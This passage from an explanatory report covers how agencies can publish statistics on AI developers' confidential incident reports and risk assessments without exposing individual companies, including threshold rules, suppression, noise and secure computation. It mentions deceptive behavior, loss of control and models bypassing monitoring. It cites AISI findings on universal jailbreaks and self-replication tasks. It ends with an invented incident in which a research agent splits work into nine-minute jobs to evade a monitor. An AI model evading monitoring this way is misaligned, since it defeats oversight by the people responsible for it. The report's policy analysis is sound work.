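Any cell that passes the dominance rule also passes the p-percent rule. If a cell passes the dominance rule, the companies outside the top two have at least p ÷ (100 + p) of the total. The largest company has at most 100 ÷ (100 + p) of the total, and p percent of that is also p ÷ (100 + p). So B's error must be at least p percent of A's figure. The dominance rule withholds everything the p-percent rule does and sometimes more, which is why *Magnitude tabular data* calls it overprotective and recommends the p-percent rule. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology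 also prefers the p-percent rule to any single dominance rule, because it protects companies more consistently. For agencies that use only dominance rules, the committee suggests a pair, such as (1, 75) with (2, 85). The total of 20 only just passes that pair, and one more incident at A would make it fail.

Merola proves a more general set of relations by treating every rule as a limit on how accurately somebody can estimate something. On this view, a (2, 80) rule protects the two largest companies' combined figure from an outsider who knows only the total. The outsider's best guess for A and B together is 20, which is 18 percent above the true 17, and the rule demands at least 25 percent. Merola then shows which protections come free with others, for a given margin of error:

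- If a combined figure is safe from a contributor, it is also safe from an outsider.
- If the combined figure of the two largest companies is safe from an outsider, the largest company's own figure is safe from the second-largest.

An agency can therefore run the strictest test first and skip the ones that follow from it.

### Which parameters offices use

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology described the US practices as they stood in 2004. Some of these agencies may have changed their rules since.

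| Office | Minimum number | Rule for large contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Research Service (US) | 3 | Each company below 60% |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service (US) | 3 | Dominance or p-percent, depending on the program |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis (US), investment and services trade | 3, as a result of the p-percent rule | p-percent |
| Census Bureau (US), economic census | Not stated | p-percent, with p secret |
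| Bureau of Labor Statistics (US) | Secret | Moving from dominance to p-percent, with values secret |
| Energy Information Administration (US) | 3 | A version of p-percent that allows for prior knowledge, with values secret |
| National Center for Health Statistics (US) | 5 | Dominance |
| Central Statistics Office (Ireland) | Data managers decide; 5 is common for business data | (2, 80) is common |

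Several offices keep their parameters secret, and *Magnitude tabular data* calls this "absolutely essential" for dominance and p-percent rules. To see why in the invented case, suppose the agency announces that it uses p = 25 and then publishes the total of 20. B knows that the other four companies reported 15 incidents between them. If B assumes that A is the largest company and that it is itself the second-largest, it can infer that C, D and E together have at least a quarter as many incidents as A, because otherwise the agency would have withheld the total. A therefore has at most 12 incidents, which is the number it reported. Without knowing p, B could conclude only that A had at most 15.

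However, Cal OES already does not have to explain its omissions. If it also kept its test secret, nobody outside the agency could tell whether it withheld a figure to protect a company or to avoid embarrassment. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology recommends that agencies publish the type of rule they use but not the number in it. A state auditor with access to both could then check that Cal OES applied the rule.

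### Where the tests fail for AI incidents

The p-percent rule gives little protection when counts are small. Statisticians designed it for amounts such as sales, where 10 percent is a meaningful margin, but incidents come in whole numbers. If the company with the most incidents reported ten or fewer, a cell passes with p at 10 as soon as a third company reports one. The rule is then no stricter than a threshold of three companies. If C and D had together reported one incident of deceptive behavior instead of three, the cell would still have passed, but B could have worked out that A had at most 9 incidents, when it had 8. An agency that expects such small counts needs a much larger p, or a minimum error stated in incidents.

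The threshold rule and the p-percent rule conflict when nobody has reported anything. A total of zero has no contributors, so it fails a threshold of three, but it passes the p-percent rule because an error of zero is not less than p percent of zero. These tests therefore can't settle whether to release a zero, which requires a policy set in advance.

A cell can also pass every test without protecting whether a particular company had any incidents. The p-percent rule protects the largest figure and treats guesses about small ones as harmless because they are so far off in percentage terms. That makes sense for sales, but for a loss of control that injured somebody, the damaging fact is that a company had any such incident at all, and readers will care far more about the difference between zero and one than between 11 and 12.

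**Knowing who contributed.** A total that passed the test can become unsafe if a footnote reveals how many companies contributed. Suppose the agency publishes the 20 with the note "based on reports from four developers". B now knows that two companies besides A reported at least one incident each, so A reported at most 13. That is only 8 percent above the true figure, so the total should fail with p at 10. A list of nil returns (companies' formal statements that they had nothing to report) could give readers the same information. The agency should run its tests again after writing the notes.

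Averages need the same care. *Magnitude tabular data* says that ratios usually pose no such problem, but makes an exception where readers can estimate the number the office divided by. For example, readers who know there are five developers can turn "an average of four incidents per developer" back into the total of 20 incidents.

**Coalitions and outside information.** If B and C share their figures, they can subtract 7 from 20 and conclude that A has at most 13. The total then fails with p at 10, although the figure of 14 incidents of deceptive behavior still passes. If D joins them, they can calculate A's figure exactly. *Magnitude tabular data* considers such coalitions rather unlikely but notes that an adviser who works for several companies could do the same calculation alone. In AI, this adviser could be an outside evaluator or a law firm. Any reader can do the calculation where companies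 have published their own incidents.

A version of the p-percent rule called the *pq rule* allows for partial knowledge. It assumes that the second-largest company can already estimate the smaller companies' combined figure to within q percent, and withholds the cell if X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ q) × x₁. With p at 10, the total of 20 fails if q is below 40, which means B can guess C, D and E's three incidents to within about one. A company that follows its competitors closely might well manage that. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology recommends the pq rule for agencies that can quantify what readers already know, but Merola thinks the difficulty of quantifying this may considerably restrict the rule's use.

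Testing is easier in a small industry. An AI regulator could look up what each of five developers has disclosed, whereas a national statistical office can't investigate what is publicly known about every company in every cell. The regulator could also test every possible coalition. For each of the five companies, a reader might hold any of 16 combinations of the other four companies' figures, which makes 80 cases that a spreadsheet can check quickly. No total is safe from a reader who holds all four of the other figures, so the regulator still has to judge how much a reader could plausibly know.

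Cox identifies a weakness in both dominance and p-percent rules. Companies contribute to more than one cell, so an office should protect them in every combination of cells that a reader could compute. For example, a developer may report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois. Even if each state tests its own table properly, a reader could expose a company by subtracting one state's total from another's, unless the three agencies compare their tables before they publish.

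The standard tests protect a company even if it has already published everything, but the agency can adjust them if the company agrees. If A waives protection, the company most at risk is B, and the companies outside the top two together need only p percent as many incidents as B's 5. If p is 30, that is 1.5, and they have 3, so the agency can publish the total it would otherwise withhold. To publish the loss-of-control figure, the agency would need B's permission as well as A's, because A could still work out B's 2 incidents from it.

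## Changing a table so that it can be released

Suppose A and B refuse permission. With a minimum of three contributors and p at 10, the agency can publish the total of 20 incidents and the 14 incidents of deceptive behavior, but not the six losses of control, which only A and B reported. The agency should first try changing the table in ways that keep every published number accurate, and withhold or distort figures only if that fails.

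### Merging categories and pooling years

The mildest change is to merge an unsafe category with another one. Three of the four types of critical safety incident in state law require actual harm, so the agency could put those three in one row and the fourth, deception, in another. If one developer had reported a theft of model weights and several others had reported losses of control, the merged row would hide the theft. But theft and loss of control call for different precautions, and readers of the merged row couldn't tell which had caused the harm.

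This merger does not help with the invented table, where loss of control is the only harmful type that anyone reported. Merging loss of control with deceptive behavior would leave only the total of 20.

The agency could instead wait a year and publish two years of figures together. Suppose in the second year A reports three losses of control, C reports two, and B and D report one each.

| Loss of control | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
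|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Second year | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Both years | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |

The two-year total of 13 has four contributors. B can subtract its own 3 and learn that A had at most 10, which is 43 percent above the true figure, so the agency can publish the total even with p at 30. It must then withhold the second year's figure of 7, although that figure would be safe alone, because subtracting it from 13 gives the first year's 6. Overlapping periods cause a similar problem. If the agency publishes a total for years one and two and another for years two and three, anyone who learns a single year's figure can work out the other two.

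Pooling years works only if more companies report the same kind of incident over the longer period. If only A and B ever report losing control of a model, a ten-year total still has two contributors. A two-year total also can't show whether incidents became more common from one year to the next.

### Delay

Delaying publication makes a disclosure less damaging but does not prevent it. If the agency released the first year's 6 after five years, B could still subtract its own 2 to get A's count, though by then A may have retired the model and fixed whatever went wrong. But readers may have learned more in the meantime about who had which incidents, so the agency should test an old figure against what they know on the day of publication.

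### Ranges and rounding

A range can give readers some information about an unsafe figure without revealing it. Suppose the agency publishes "5 to 9" for loss of control. If B knows that nobody else contributed, it can subtract its own 2 and learn that A had between 3 and 7, a fairly wide margin around the true 4. But A can subtract its own 4 and learn that at least one competitor also lost control of a model, which B may want to hide.

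A range of "1 to 9" avoids this, because either company's own incidents could account for all of it. The agency could then publish:

- all incidents: 20;
- deceptive behavior: 10 to 19;
- loss of control: 1 to 9.

Subtraction narrows the second range only to between 11 and 19. Readers learn the exact total and that both kinds of incident occurred. This is probably the best version of the table that the agency can release. The agency has to set its ranges before it sees the reports, because ranges chosen to fit the data can reveal the data. It should also give zero its own category so that readers can tell whether any incidents occurred.

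Rounding is similar but easier to misread. Rounded to the nearest five, the table becomes 20, 15 and 5. Readers who know the method can infer that there were between 3 and 7 losses of control, so B can infer that A had at most 5. That is 25 percent above the true figure, which is enough protection if p is 10 but not if it is 30. Readers who don't know the method may quote the 5 as an exact count. Rounding would also turn one or two losses of control into zero, a serious error when each of those incidents must have injured or killed someone.

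Rounded tables can also reveal more than they seem to. Suppose there had been seven incidents of each type, 14 in all. If each number is rounded separately to the nearest 5, the parts become 5 and 5, and the total becomes 15. A reader can then work out that each part is 6 or 7, because neither can be more than 7 and the total must be at least 13. An agency can prevent this by choosing which way to round each number so that the published table adds up, for instance 5, 10 and 15.

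### Withholding figures

Statistical offices most often protect business tables by leaving figures out, which they call *suppression*. Withholding only the unsafe figure rarely works. In an example from *Magnitude tabular data*, the three parts of an economic sector produced goods worth €56,600 million in total. If an office publishes that total and the figures for two of the parts, €47,600 million and €8,002 million, anyone can subtract to find the withheld €998 million.

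The agency in the invented case has to withhold the 14 along with the 6, even though the 14 is safe, because anyone could subtract the 14 from the total of 20 to get the 6. Withholding an unsafe figure is *primary suppression*, and withholding a safe one to protect it is *secondary suppression*. Together they protect A well. B knows that the other four developers reported 15 incidents between them, so it can infer only that A had from 0 to 15 losses of control. But the table now gives scientists only the total.

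The agency could instead publish the 14 and withhold the total. *Magnitude tabular data* advises offices to preserve totals as far as possible, because offices exist mainly to provide summaries of whole industries. The choice is less obvious for AI, because "14 incidents of deceptive behavior" is more informative than "20 incidents of some kind". With p at 30, the 14 is also the only one of the two figures that the agency could publish.

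In a more detailed table, hiding one figure requires withholding more of the others. Suppose the agency also divided the incidents by whether they involved internal use, and published the totals for every row and column. To hide one figure other than a total, it would have to withhold another in the same row, another in the same column, and the figure that forms a rectangle with those three. With two types of incident and two types of use, those four figures are the entire table except for the totals.

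### How researchers fill in withheld figures

Suppression can also fail when an office has to hide millions of figures at once. The US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns reports how many people work in each of about 1,000 industries in every county. Isserman and Westervelt (2006), in *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, counted 1.5 million withheld employment figures in the 2002 data, about two-thirds of the total. The Bureau replaced each with a range, such as 20 to 99 employees.

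The Bureau also published many figures that had to add up, with county figures summing to state figures, state figures to national ones, and detailed industries to broader ones. Isserman and Westervelt used these relationships to find the narrowest possible range for each missing number, then repeatedly adjusted their estimates until the estimates satisfied millions of such constraints.

Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, turned the task into a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. For each withheld figure xᵢ, the Bureau's range has a lower end, an upper end and a midpoint mᵢ. The program chooses all the figures together to minimize

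|x₁ − m₁| + |x₂ − m₂| + |x₃ − m₃| + …

while keeping every figure inside its range and making every sum come out right. A single year involves five to seven million figures, and Yale's computing cluster solved each year in about 20 minutes.

Their example from Autauga County, Alabama, works just like the invented table. In 2010 the county had 33 workers in a broad sector that includes agriculture and forestry, and 27 of them worked in one part of it. The Bureau withheld the figure for the only other part and gave a range of 0 to 19 instead, but subtraction gives 6. This answer is slightly uncertain because, from 2007, the Bureau also altered its published figures by small random percentages. Allowing for a change of up to 2 percent in each figure, the missing number must be 5, 6 or 7.

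Eckert and colleagues estimated every withheld figure from 1975 to 2016, but they warn that nothing guarantees the estimates are correct. Most fell at the midpoint of the Bureau's range, which is where the program puts a figure unless the sums require another value. They wanted to give economists a usable dataset, so they did not measure how many employers a determined rival could expose. Autauga County shows that the sums can reveal at least some withheld figures almost exactly.

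Withheld figures also do not become safe with age. In *The Early County Business Pattern Files*, Eckert, Lam and colleagues (2022) digitized the tables from 1946 to 1974 and filled in their gaps by the same method, about 75 years after the Bureau published the oldest of them.

The Bureau eventually blocked direct use of the method. Since the 2017 data, it has left out any entry with fewer than three workplaces without marking the gap, so readers can no longer tell a withheld entry from an industry that doesn't exist in that county. An AI regulator could drop a row in the same way, but the law names only four types of incident, so readers would notice which was missing. They would not know whether nobody had reported such an incident or one company had, which is the most important thing to know about a loss of control.

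A regulator can try these attacks on its own table before publishing. For each withheld figure, it should work out the smallest and largest values consistent with everything it plans to release. It should then repeat the calculation for each developer, adding what that developer knows from its own reports.

### Subtracting one report from another

Published figures can expose a company when combined, even if they appear in different tables. The National Academies' *Federal Statistics, Multiple Data Sources, and Privacy Protection* (2017) warns that people can breach privacy by combining correct statistics with information from other sources. For AI incidents, that information is most likely to come from another state's annual report.

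The three states' totals won't match, because the states won't always receive the same reports or count them over the same period. Subtracting one total from another could therefore reveal information. A developer that identifies a critical safety incident on 20 December has to tell New York within 72 hours but can wait until 4 January to tell California. Even if both states published figures for the same calendar year, the incident could appear in New York's but not in California's.

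Suppose New York publishes the total of 20, while California publishes 17 because three incidents from late December arrived too late. Both totals are safe with p at 10, but a reader can subtract one from the other. If all three late incidents came from A, the two states have together published a figure with one contributor. A reader who remembers news of a problem at A that month can guess that the incidents came from A.

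Federal reporting could cause a larger gap, because New York requires copies of federally filed reports and Illinois does not. Suppose A files federally and the other four developers file directly with both states.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Illinois | none received | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

New York's total is safe on its own, and so is Illinois's, which has three contributors. But subtracting one from the other gives A's exact figure, and neither agency would notice this unless they compared tables.

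Readers can sometimes learn confidential information by comparing two reports from the same agency. If an organization withdraws an incident and the agency corrects last year's total from 20 to 19, readers learn that someone withdrew an incident and may be able to guess who. The agency can reduce this risk by saving up corrections and publishing several at once.

### Adding random noise

All these methods depend on guessing what readers know. *Differential privacy* avoids that by adding random noise to a figure, so that the published result would be almost as likely without any one protected unit's data. Formally, take any two sets of reports that differ only in one protected unit, and any group of possible results S. The method is ε-differentially private if

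P(result in S, with the unit) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the unit),

and the same holds with the two sets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 1, including the unit can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a particular incident was in the data could become at most 73 percent sure after seeing the published figure, however much else they knew.

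The usual method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. Its standard deviation has to be √2 × (the most one unit can change the figure) ÷ ε. The amount of noise therefore depends heavily on whether the unit the agency protects is one incident or one developer. For the total of 20, with ε at 1 and each developer capped at 12 incidents, the two settings compare as follows.

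| | Protecting one incident | Protecting one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one unit can change the total | 1 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 17 |
| Where 95 percent of published results fall | 17 to 23 | −16 to 56 |
| How much A's 12 incidents together can change the likelihood of a result | Up to about 163,000 times | Up to 2.7 times |

Protecting each incident separately gives a useful figure but little protection to A, because the guarantee weakens to a factor of e¹² for A's 12 incidents together. A reader who knew the other developers' eight incidents could subtract them from the published figure and usually come within three of A's true number.

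Protecting developers makes the figure almost useless. The agency would publish a negative number of incidents about 9 percent of the time. It could replace negative numbers with zero, but readers still couldn't tell a year with few incidents from an alarming one.

The agency has to choose the cap in advance. In this example the cap happens to equal A's count, so if the agency had set it by looking at the largest report, it would be publishing A's figure. A cap of three incidents per developer would cut the standard deviation to about 4.2, but the total before noise would be 9 instead of 20, because the agency would count only three incidents each from A and B.

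Adding noise works badly here even for the statistic best suited to it. If the agency publishes only the number of developers that reported any incident, each developer can change that count by at most one, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. The true count is 4 out of 5, and noise of that size could easily turn it into 2 or 6. The same noise would be negligible in a survey of 5,000 companies.

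Differential privacy has the advantage that the loss of protection is predictable when several agencies publish the same total, because the values of ε add up. If California, New York and Illinois each released the total with independent noise, the combined ε would be 3, and readers could average the three results to cut the standard deviation of the noise from 17 to about 10. This predictability lets an agency budget for future releases in a way that the p-percent rule does not allow.

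Simpler kinds of noise don't solve the problem. The Census Bureau's method for County Business Patterns changes figures by a percentage, typically under 5 percent. That is a meaningful change to a county's employment, but 5 percent of A's 12 incidents is 0.6, so the agency would probably round the result to 11, 12 or 13.

### Privacy rules built for businesses

Differential privacy is hard to apply to business data, even in large industries, because a few companies are so much bigger than the rest that noise large enough to hide them obscures the data on everyone else. Researchers found that standard algorithms added so much noise to the US Census Bureau's tables linking employers and employees that the results weren't useful, so they wrote new definitions of privacy based on the protections that the relevant laws require.

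Other researchers let the strength of protection vary with a company's size. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) describes per-record differential privacy, in which each record has its own guarantee and records that affect the statistic more get weaker ones. The office can then add less noise, but its largest contributors get less protection. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) develops methods in which the guarantee weakens more gradually as a contribution grows. For AI incidents, any such scheme gives the least protection to the company with the most incidents, which has the most to hide.

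*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) proposes a version for US employment statistics that measures the distance between two figures by the difference between their square roots. An office chooses a distance within which a company's true figure should be hard to distinguish from others. With a distance of 1, the range for a workplace with 10,000 employees is 9,801 to 10,201, a margin of about 2 percent. For a developer with 12 incidents, the range is about 6 to 20, and for a developer with one incident, it includes zero.

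The square root gives small figures much more protection, relative to their size, than large ones, while traditional methods are designed to give every business the same percentage margin. The square root suits incident counts better than a percentage rule because it can hide whether a small contributor had any incidents. It still needs a lot of noise when the total is small. One way to apply it is to add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the square root of the total. If the total is 20, its square root is about 4.5, and a typical error would put the published figure as low as 12 or as high as 30. That is better than noise with a standard deviation of 17, but a simple range would be more informative and always true.

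### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Companies may also worry that the agency's staff could leak their reports or that hackers could break into its computers. *Secure computation* lets several parties calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone.

In a simple version, A picks a secret random number, say 731, adds its 12 incidents and passes 743 to B. B adds 5 and passes 748 to C, C adds 2 and passes 750 to D, and D adds 1 and passes 751 to E. E has no incidents to add and returns 751 to A, which subtracts 731 and announces the total of 20. None of them has seen another's figure. However, A and C could work out that B added 5 by comparing the number A sent with the number C received. Practical systems use encryption to prevent this.

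*SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) introduced Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement, a system of this kind that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for losses from cyberattacks. Each company encrypts its data, and a central server adds up the encrypted numbers, which it cannot read. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, nobody can read the result until every participant has used its own key to unlock it.

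In the first trial, seven large companies (six, according to a later paper from the project) contributed data on 50 security incidents, MIT News reported in *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. The trial identified three kinds of security failure that had each cost the group more than $1 million, including failures to stop malware. Many companies had previously refused to pool such data through a trusted intermediary, so the trial showed that secure computation can produce statistics that would not otherwise exist.

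The encryption worked perfectly, but it did not make those statistics safe to publish. Every company in the trial said that it blocked unauthorized ports, the network connections that outsiders should not be able to use. Anyone who saw the total and knew that a company had taken part therefore knew its answer. That answer was flattering, but the total would also have exposed the companies if they had all admitted to leaving the ports open.

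Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* (2024) showed more broadly that SCRAM's totals revealed sensitive information about individual participants. Magrefty used a linear program, much as Eckert and colleagues did with employment figures. More totals give such a program more information. For a later group of 25 companies, *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, lists 161 separate outputs, including the cost of failures in each of 22 security measures and the number of incidents in each of five bands of financial loss.

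SCRAM's researchers faced the same problem as the invented agency when they looked for a remedy. *Beyond Cryptography* (Pence, 2022) sought an alternative to differential privacy because the system had few contributors and its users could tolerate little noise. Magrefty also judged existing methods inadequate for small groups and proposed two new ones. One turns numbers into yes-or-no questions and randomizes some of the answers, while the other groups similar values and publishes summaries of each group. The project has also recruited larger groups. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) presents results from 84 organizations in a study of city governments. A regulator of frontier AI can't recruit that many contributors, because there are fewer than 84 frontier developers.

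Secure computation would produce the same total of six losses of control for the invented table, and B could still subtract its 2. It could even make matters worse, because nobody would see the reports and notice that only two companies contributed. The developers would have to build that check into the encrypted calculation, so that it returned "withheld" whenever a figure was unsafe. This is harder than addition, because the p-percent rule requires finding the two largest contributions without revealing them. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes SCRAM as a fairly simple prototype limited to counts and sums.

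Hidden inputs are also hard to correct. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* reports that one company in the original trial submitted wrongly formatted data. Reynolds and colleagues later checked submissions automatically before accepting them, but they still couldn't inspect individual entries or clean them in the usual way. With five developers, one misplaced digit could change the total by more than all the genuine incidents combined.

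State agencies already have a legal right to receive incident reports, so they don't need secure computation to count them. Secure computation would be more useful for information that developers aren't obliged to give anyone, such as how often their monitoring systems catch a model misbehaving during internal work. Developers might contribute that information if no official could read it. Before unlocking a total from five companies, each would still need to decide whether it was safe for the other four to see.

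## Summarising risk assessments and incident descriptions

Much of what developers send to regulators is prose. An agency has to turn this prose into counts before it can apply the tests and alterations that protect a table of numbers. Social scientists do this by *coding*, which means looking in every document for answers to the same questions and then counting the answers.

### Writing the questions

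Before reading the documents, the agency should write a *codebook*, a fixed list of questions with the permitted answers and rules for borderline cases. If it reads the documents first, it will be tempted to ask about whatever was most striking, which is often something only one developer did.

Answers about what a developer did are easier to pool than answers about what it concluded, because two developers can call a risk "low" and mean different things. Even people who have seen much of the same evidence can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The agency should describe a count of developers' conclusions as a count of opinions held by interested parties.

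The codebook also needs a rule for topics that a document doesn't mention. California sets no minimum content for an assessment, so a developer may have tested its monitoring thoroughly and left the tests out of its summary. If a coder recorded "no" in that case, the agency would publish a false statistic. It is safer to code only what the document contains, and to publish "three summaries described such a test" instead of "three developers ran such a test".

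Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the people involved in an incident may give different accounts of it, with no single true version. They also distinguish the autonomy that a company designed an AI agent to have from the autonomy the agent had during the incident. Suppose an agent writes code that exposes private data, and a person approves the code without reading it closely. One person classifying the incident might record that a human was in control, and another that the agent acted alone. The codebook needs a rule for such cases before classification begins.

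### Checking that two people agree

Two officials should then code every document without seeing each other's answers. For internal-use assessments in California, both would have to be among the few staff with a specific need to know the information.

Suppose they look for five things in the summaries from five developers, which makes 25 yes-or-no answers. They both answer yes 14 times and both answer no eight times. In the other three cases they disagree, so they agree 88 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and a common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

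κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the first coder answered yes 15 times and the second 16 times, the agreement expected by chance is

(15/25 × 16/25) + (10/25 × 9/25) = 0.528,

and kappa is (0.88 − 0.528) ÷ (1 − 0.528), or about 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By the usual conventions 0.75 is good, though 25 answers are too few to measure it precisely.

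Kappa is almost meaningless for a single question about five summaries. If one coder answers yes for all five and the other for four, they agree 80 percent of the time, but chance agreement is also 80 percent, so kappa is zero. Publishing these figures for each question would also be unsafe, because with five summaries, 80 percent agreement and a kappa of zero are possible only if one coder gave the same answer for all five and the other gave a different answer for one. The agency should publish one figure for the whole exercise. It could also try the codebook on developers' public risk reports, which would give it more practice and let outsiders check the coding. The two coders can then discuss their remaining disagreements and settle on one answer to each question.

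An AI model could do some of this work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to sort more than 1,000 public software interfaces for finance into five levels, according to how much they let AI agents do on their own, and people reviewed the results. A regulator with hundreds of incident descriptions might save time this way, but one with five assessments would save very little. The regulator would also have to run the model on its own computers, because using a developer's commercial service could mean sending that developer its competitors' confidential assessments.

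### Hiding the exception

Here are the invented results after the coders have settled their disagreements.

| What the summary contains | A | B | C | D | E | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conclusion that catastrophic risk from internal use is low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| A test of whether models could evade monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| A review by someone outside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
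| A case of a model bypassing monitoring during real work | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Models that work for over a day without a human check | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

Publishing "four of five" for the second row would be dangerous because E would learn its competitors' answers. An outsider could also identify E as the exception if A, B, C and D have all written about such a test in their public documents.

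The wording has to include the case where all five described a test. If the agency publishes "at least three of five", a reader who knows that A, B, C and D described one can't tell whether E did. If the agency instead publishes "most", meaning "more than half but not all", the same reader can work out that E didn't. The agency could define "most" as three, four or five, but many readers will still assume it means "not all", so the number is clearer.

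The agency then has to use this wording even when the true count is five. If it published "all five" for the first row, readers would infer that "at least three" in the second row meant three or four, and E would be exposed again. It can describe a count of one or two as "some". From "some summaries reported a model bypassing monitoring", A can't tell whether any other company reported a case. The published version would be:

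- low risk, tests of monitoring and outside review: at least three of five summaries each;
- models bypassing monitoring, and models working for over a day unchecked: some summaries each.

This protects E but withholds useful information from scientists, who can't tell whether all five developers test their monitoring or two of them don't mention doing so. They will also miss some changes, such as a rise from three to five, and overestimate others, such as a rise from two to three, which would turn "some" into "at least three". If only one company had announced that year that it was starting outside reviews, readers could work out from the new wording that the count had risen from exactly two to exactly three.

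The agency also shouldn't publish the five columns with the letters in place of names. Anyone who recognized E from one answer would learn E's other four answers. AISI took this risk in May 2024, when it published test results for five models identified only by color. The colors let readers compare one model's strengths and weaknesses across tests.

### The UK's pooled test results

AISI stopped using colors as code names for models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools two years of tests on more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to 18 December 2025 and describes it as a way to improve public understanding with tested evidence. Until then, AISI had mainly shared its results with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

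AISI did not label the models or companies in its own test results, and told readers not to use the report to compare them. Many of its charts show time on one axis and the best score so far on the other, with a line that steps up whenever a new model sets a record. The main findings include these:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cybersecurity tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
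| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified tasks related to a model copying itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

AISI also estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and it found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. An international assessment can include findings like these even if AISI doesn't disclose which model got which score.

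AISI's published results are less anonymous than they look. Each step in a best-so-far line is a single model's score, so it would fail a threshold rule that requires more than one contributor. AISI plotted the scores by each model's first release date, which anyone can compare with a public list of releases. The safeguards comparison labels its two models only as Model A and Model B, but the accompanying text mentions new defenses at OpenAI and Anthropic, which could help readers guess who developed them.

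AISI also reported finding "universal jailbreaks", attacks that work across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it tested. This is group disclosure, because anyone who knows that AISI tested a company's model now knows that the model's safeguards failed. It is also one of the most informative sentences in the report, and readers would have learned much less from "at least half the systems".

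A state regulator can't simply copy AISI's approach. AISI generated its own data by giving models the same tasks, and outsiders can run similar tests on any publicly available model, but nobody outside a developer can reproduce its internal-use assessment. A few companies also make most of the leading models, so 30 models represent fewer than 30 contributors.

AISI did not name the models, and it withheld details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so readers could not rerun those tests to check the scores. It sometimes tested a later version of a model but plotted the result at the earlier version's release date, which it warned could make progress look slower than it was. It also ran some tests before a model's release or with different safeguards from the public version, and readers couldn't tell which results came from those tests.

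AISI planned to publish regular editions, but in October 2026 its home page still linked to the first report and to no later one. The page also featured a newer study of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The study's summary names two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compares them with unnamed "frontier closed models" released four to seven months earlier. Naming the open-weight models reveals little confidential information, since anyone can download and test them.

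### Pooling forecasts and confidential evaluations

The EU's AI Office has considered pooling companies' capability forecasts, which are closer to risk assessments. Companies that sign the safety part of its code of practice have to estimate when their models might reach more dangerous levels of capability. In March 2026 the office and signatories discussed a survey of individual forecasts, to be "aggregated and anonymised". The aim is to combine companies' estimates into an overall view of the industry, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, an account by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

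The choice of summary matters a great deal with so few forecasts. Suppose five companies expect to reach some level of capability in 6, 9, 14, 20 and 36 months. The median, 14 months, is one company's forecast, and the range, 6 to 36 months, reveals two more. The average, 17 months, matches no company's forecast, but the one late forecast raises it, and it doesn't show how much the companies disagree. A statement such as "At least three of five expect to reach this level within two years" would be safer than the median or the range, and would still give scientists some idea of the timing. A forecast can reveal a company's plans, so even an anonymous forecast could be valuable to a competitor that already has a rough idea of whose it is.

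The survey does not seem to have advanced publicly. The next meeting, on 17 July, dealt with monitoring models after release and with clauses that let a company relax its precautions if a competitor releases something unsafe. Neither CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* nor CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* mentions the forecasts.

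Outside evaluators have gone further than regulators. In a 2026 pilot, METR used confidential information from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI to write a private report for each company alongside its first Frontier Risk Report, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it. The companies took part under negotiated agreements, whereas developers have to send their assessments to a regulator.

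METR's later review of Anthropic's risk report shows what such an agreement can contain. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. A state agency could likewise tell readers when an omission affects a conclusion.

### Why descriptions identify developers

Descriptions of single incidents are the riskiest thing an agency could publish. Suppose a developer files this invented statement:

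> On 9 June, our research agent found that the cluster monitor skipped jobs under ten minutes. The agent split a training run into nine-minute jobs and wrote in its log, "Short jobs keep things moving without extra review."

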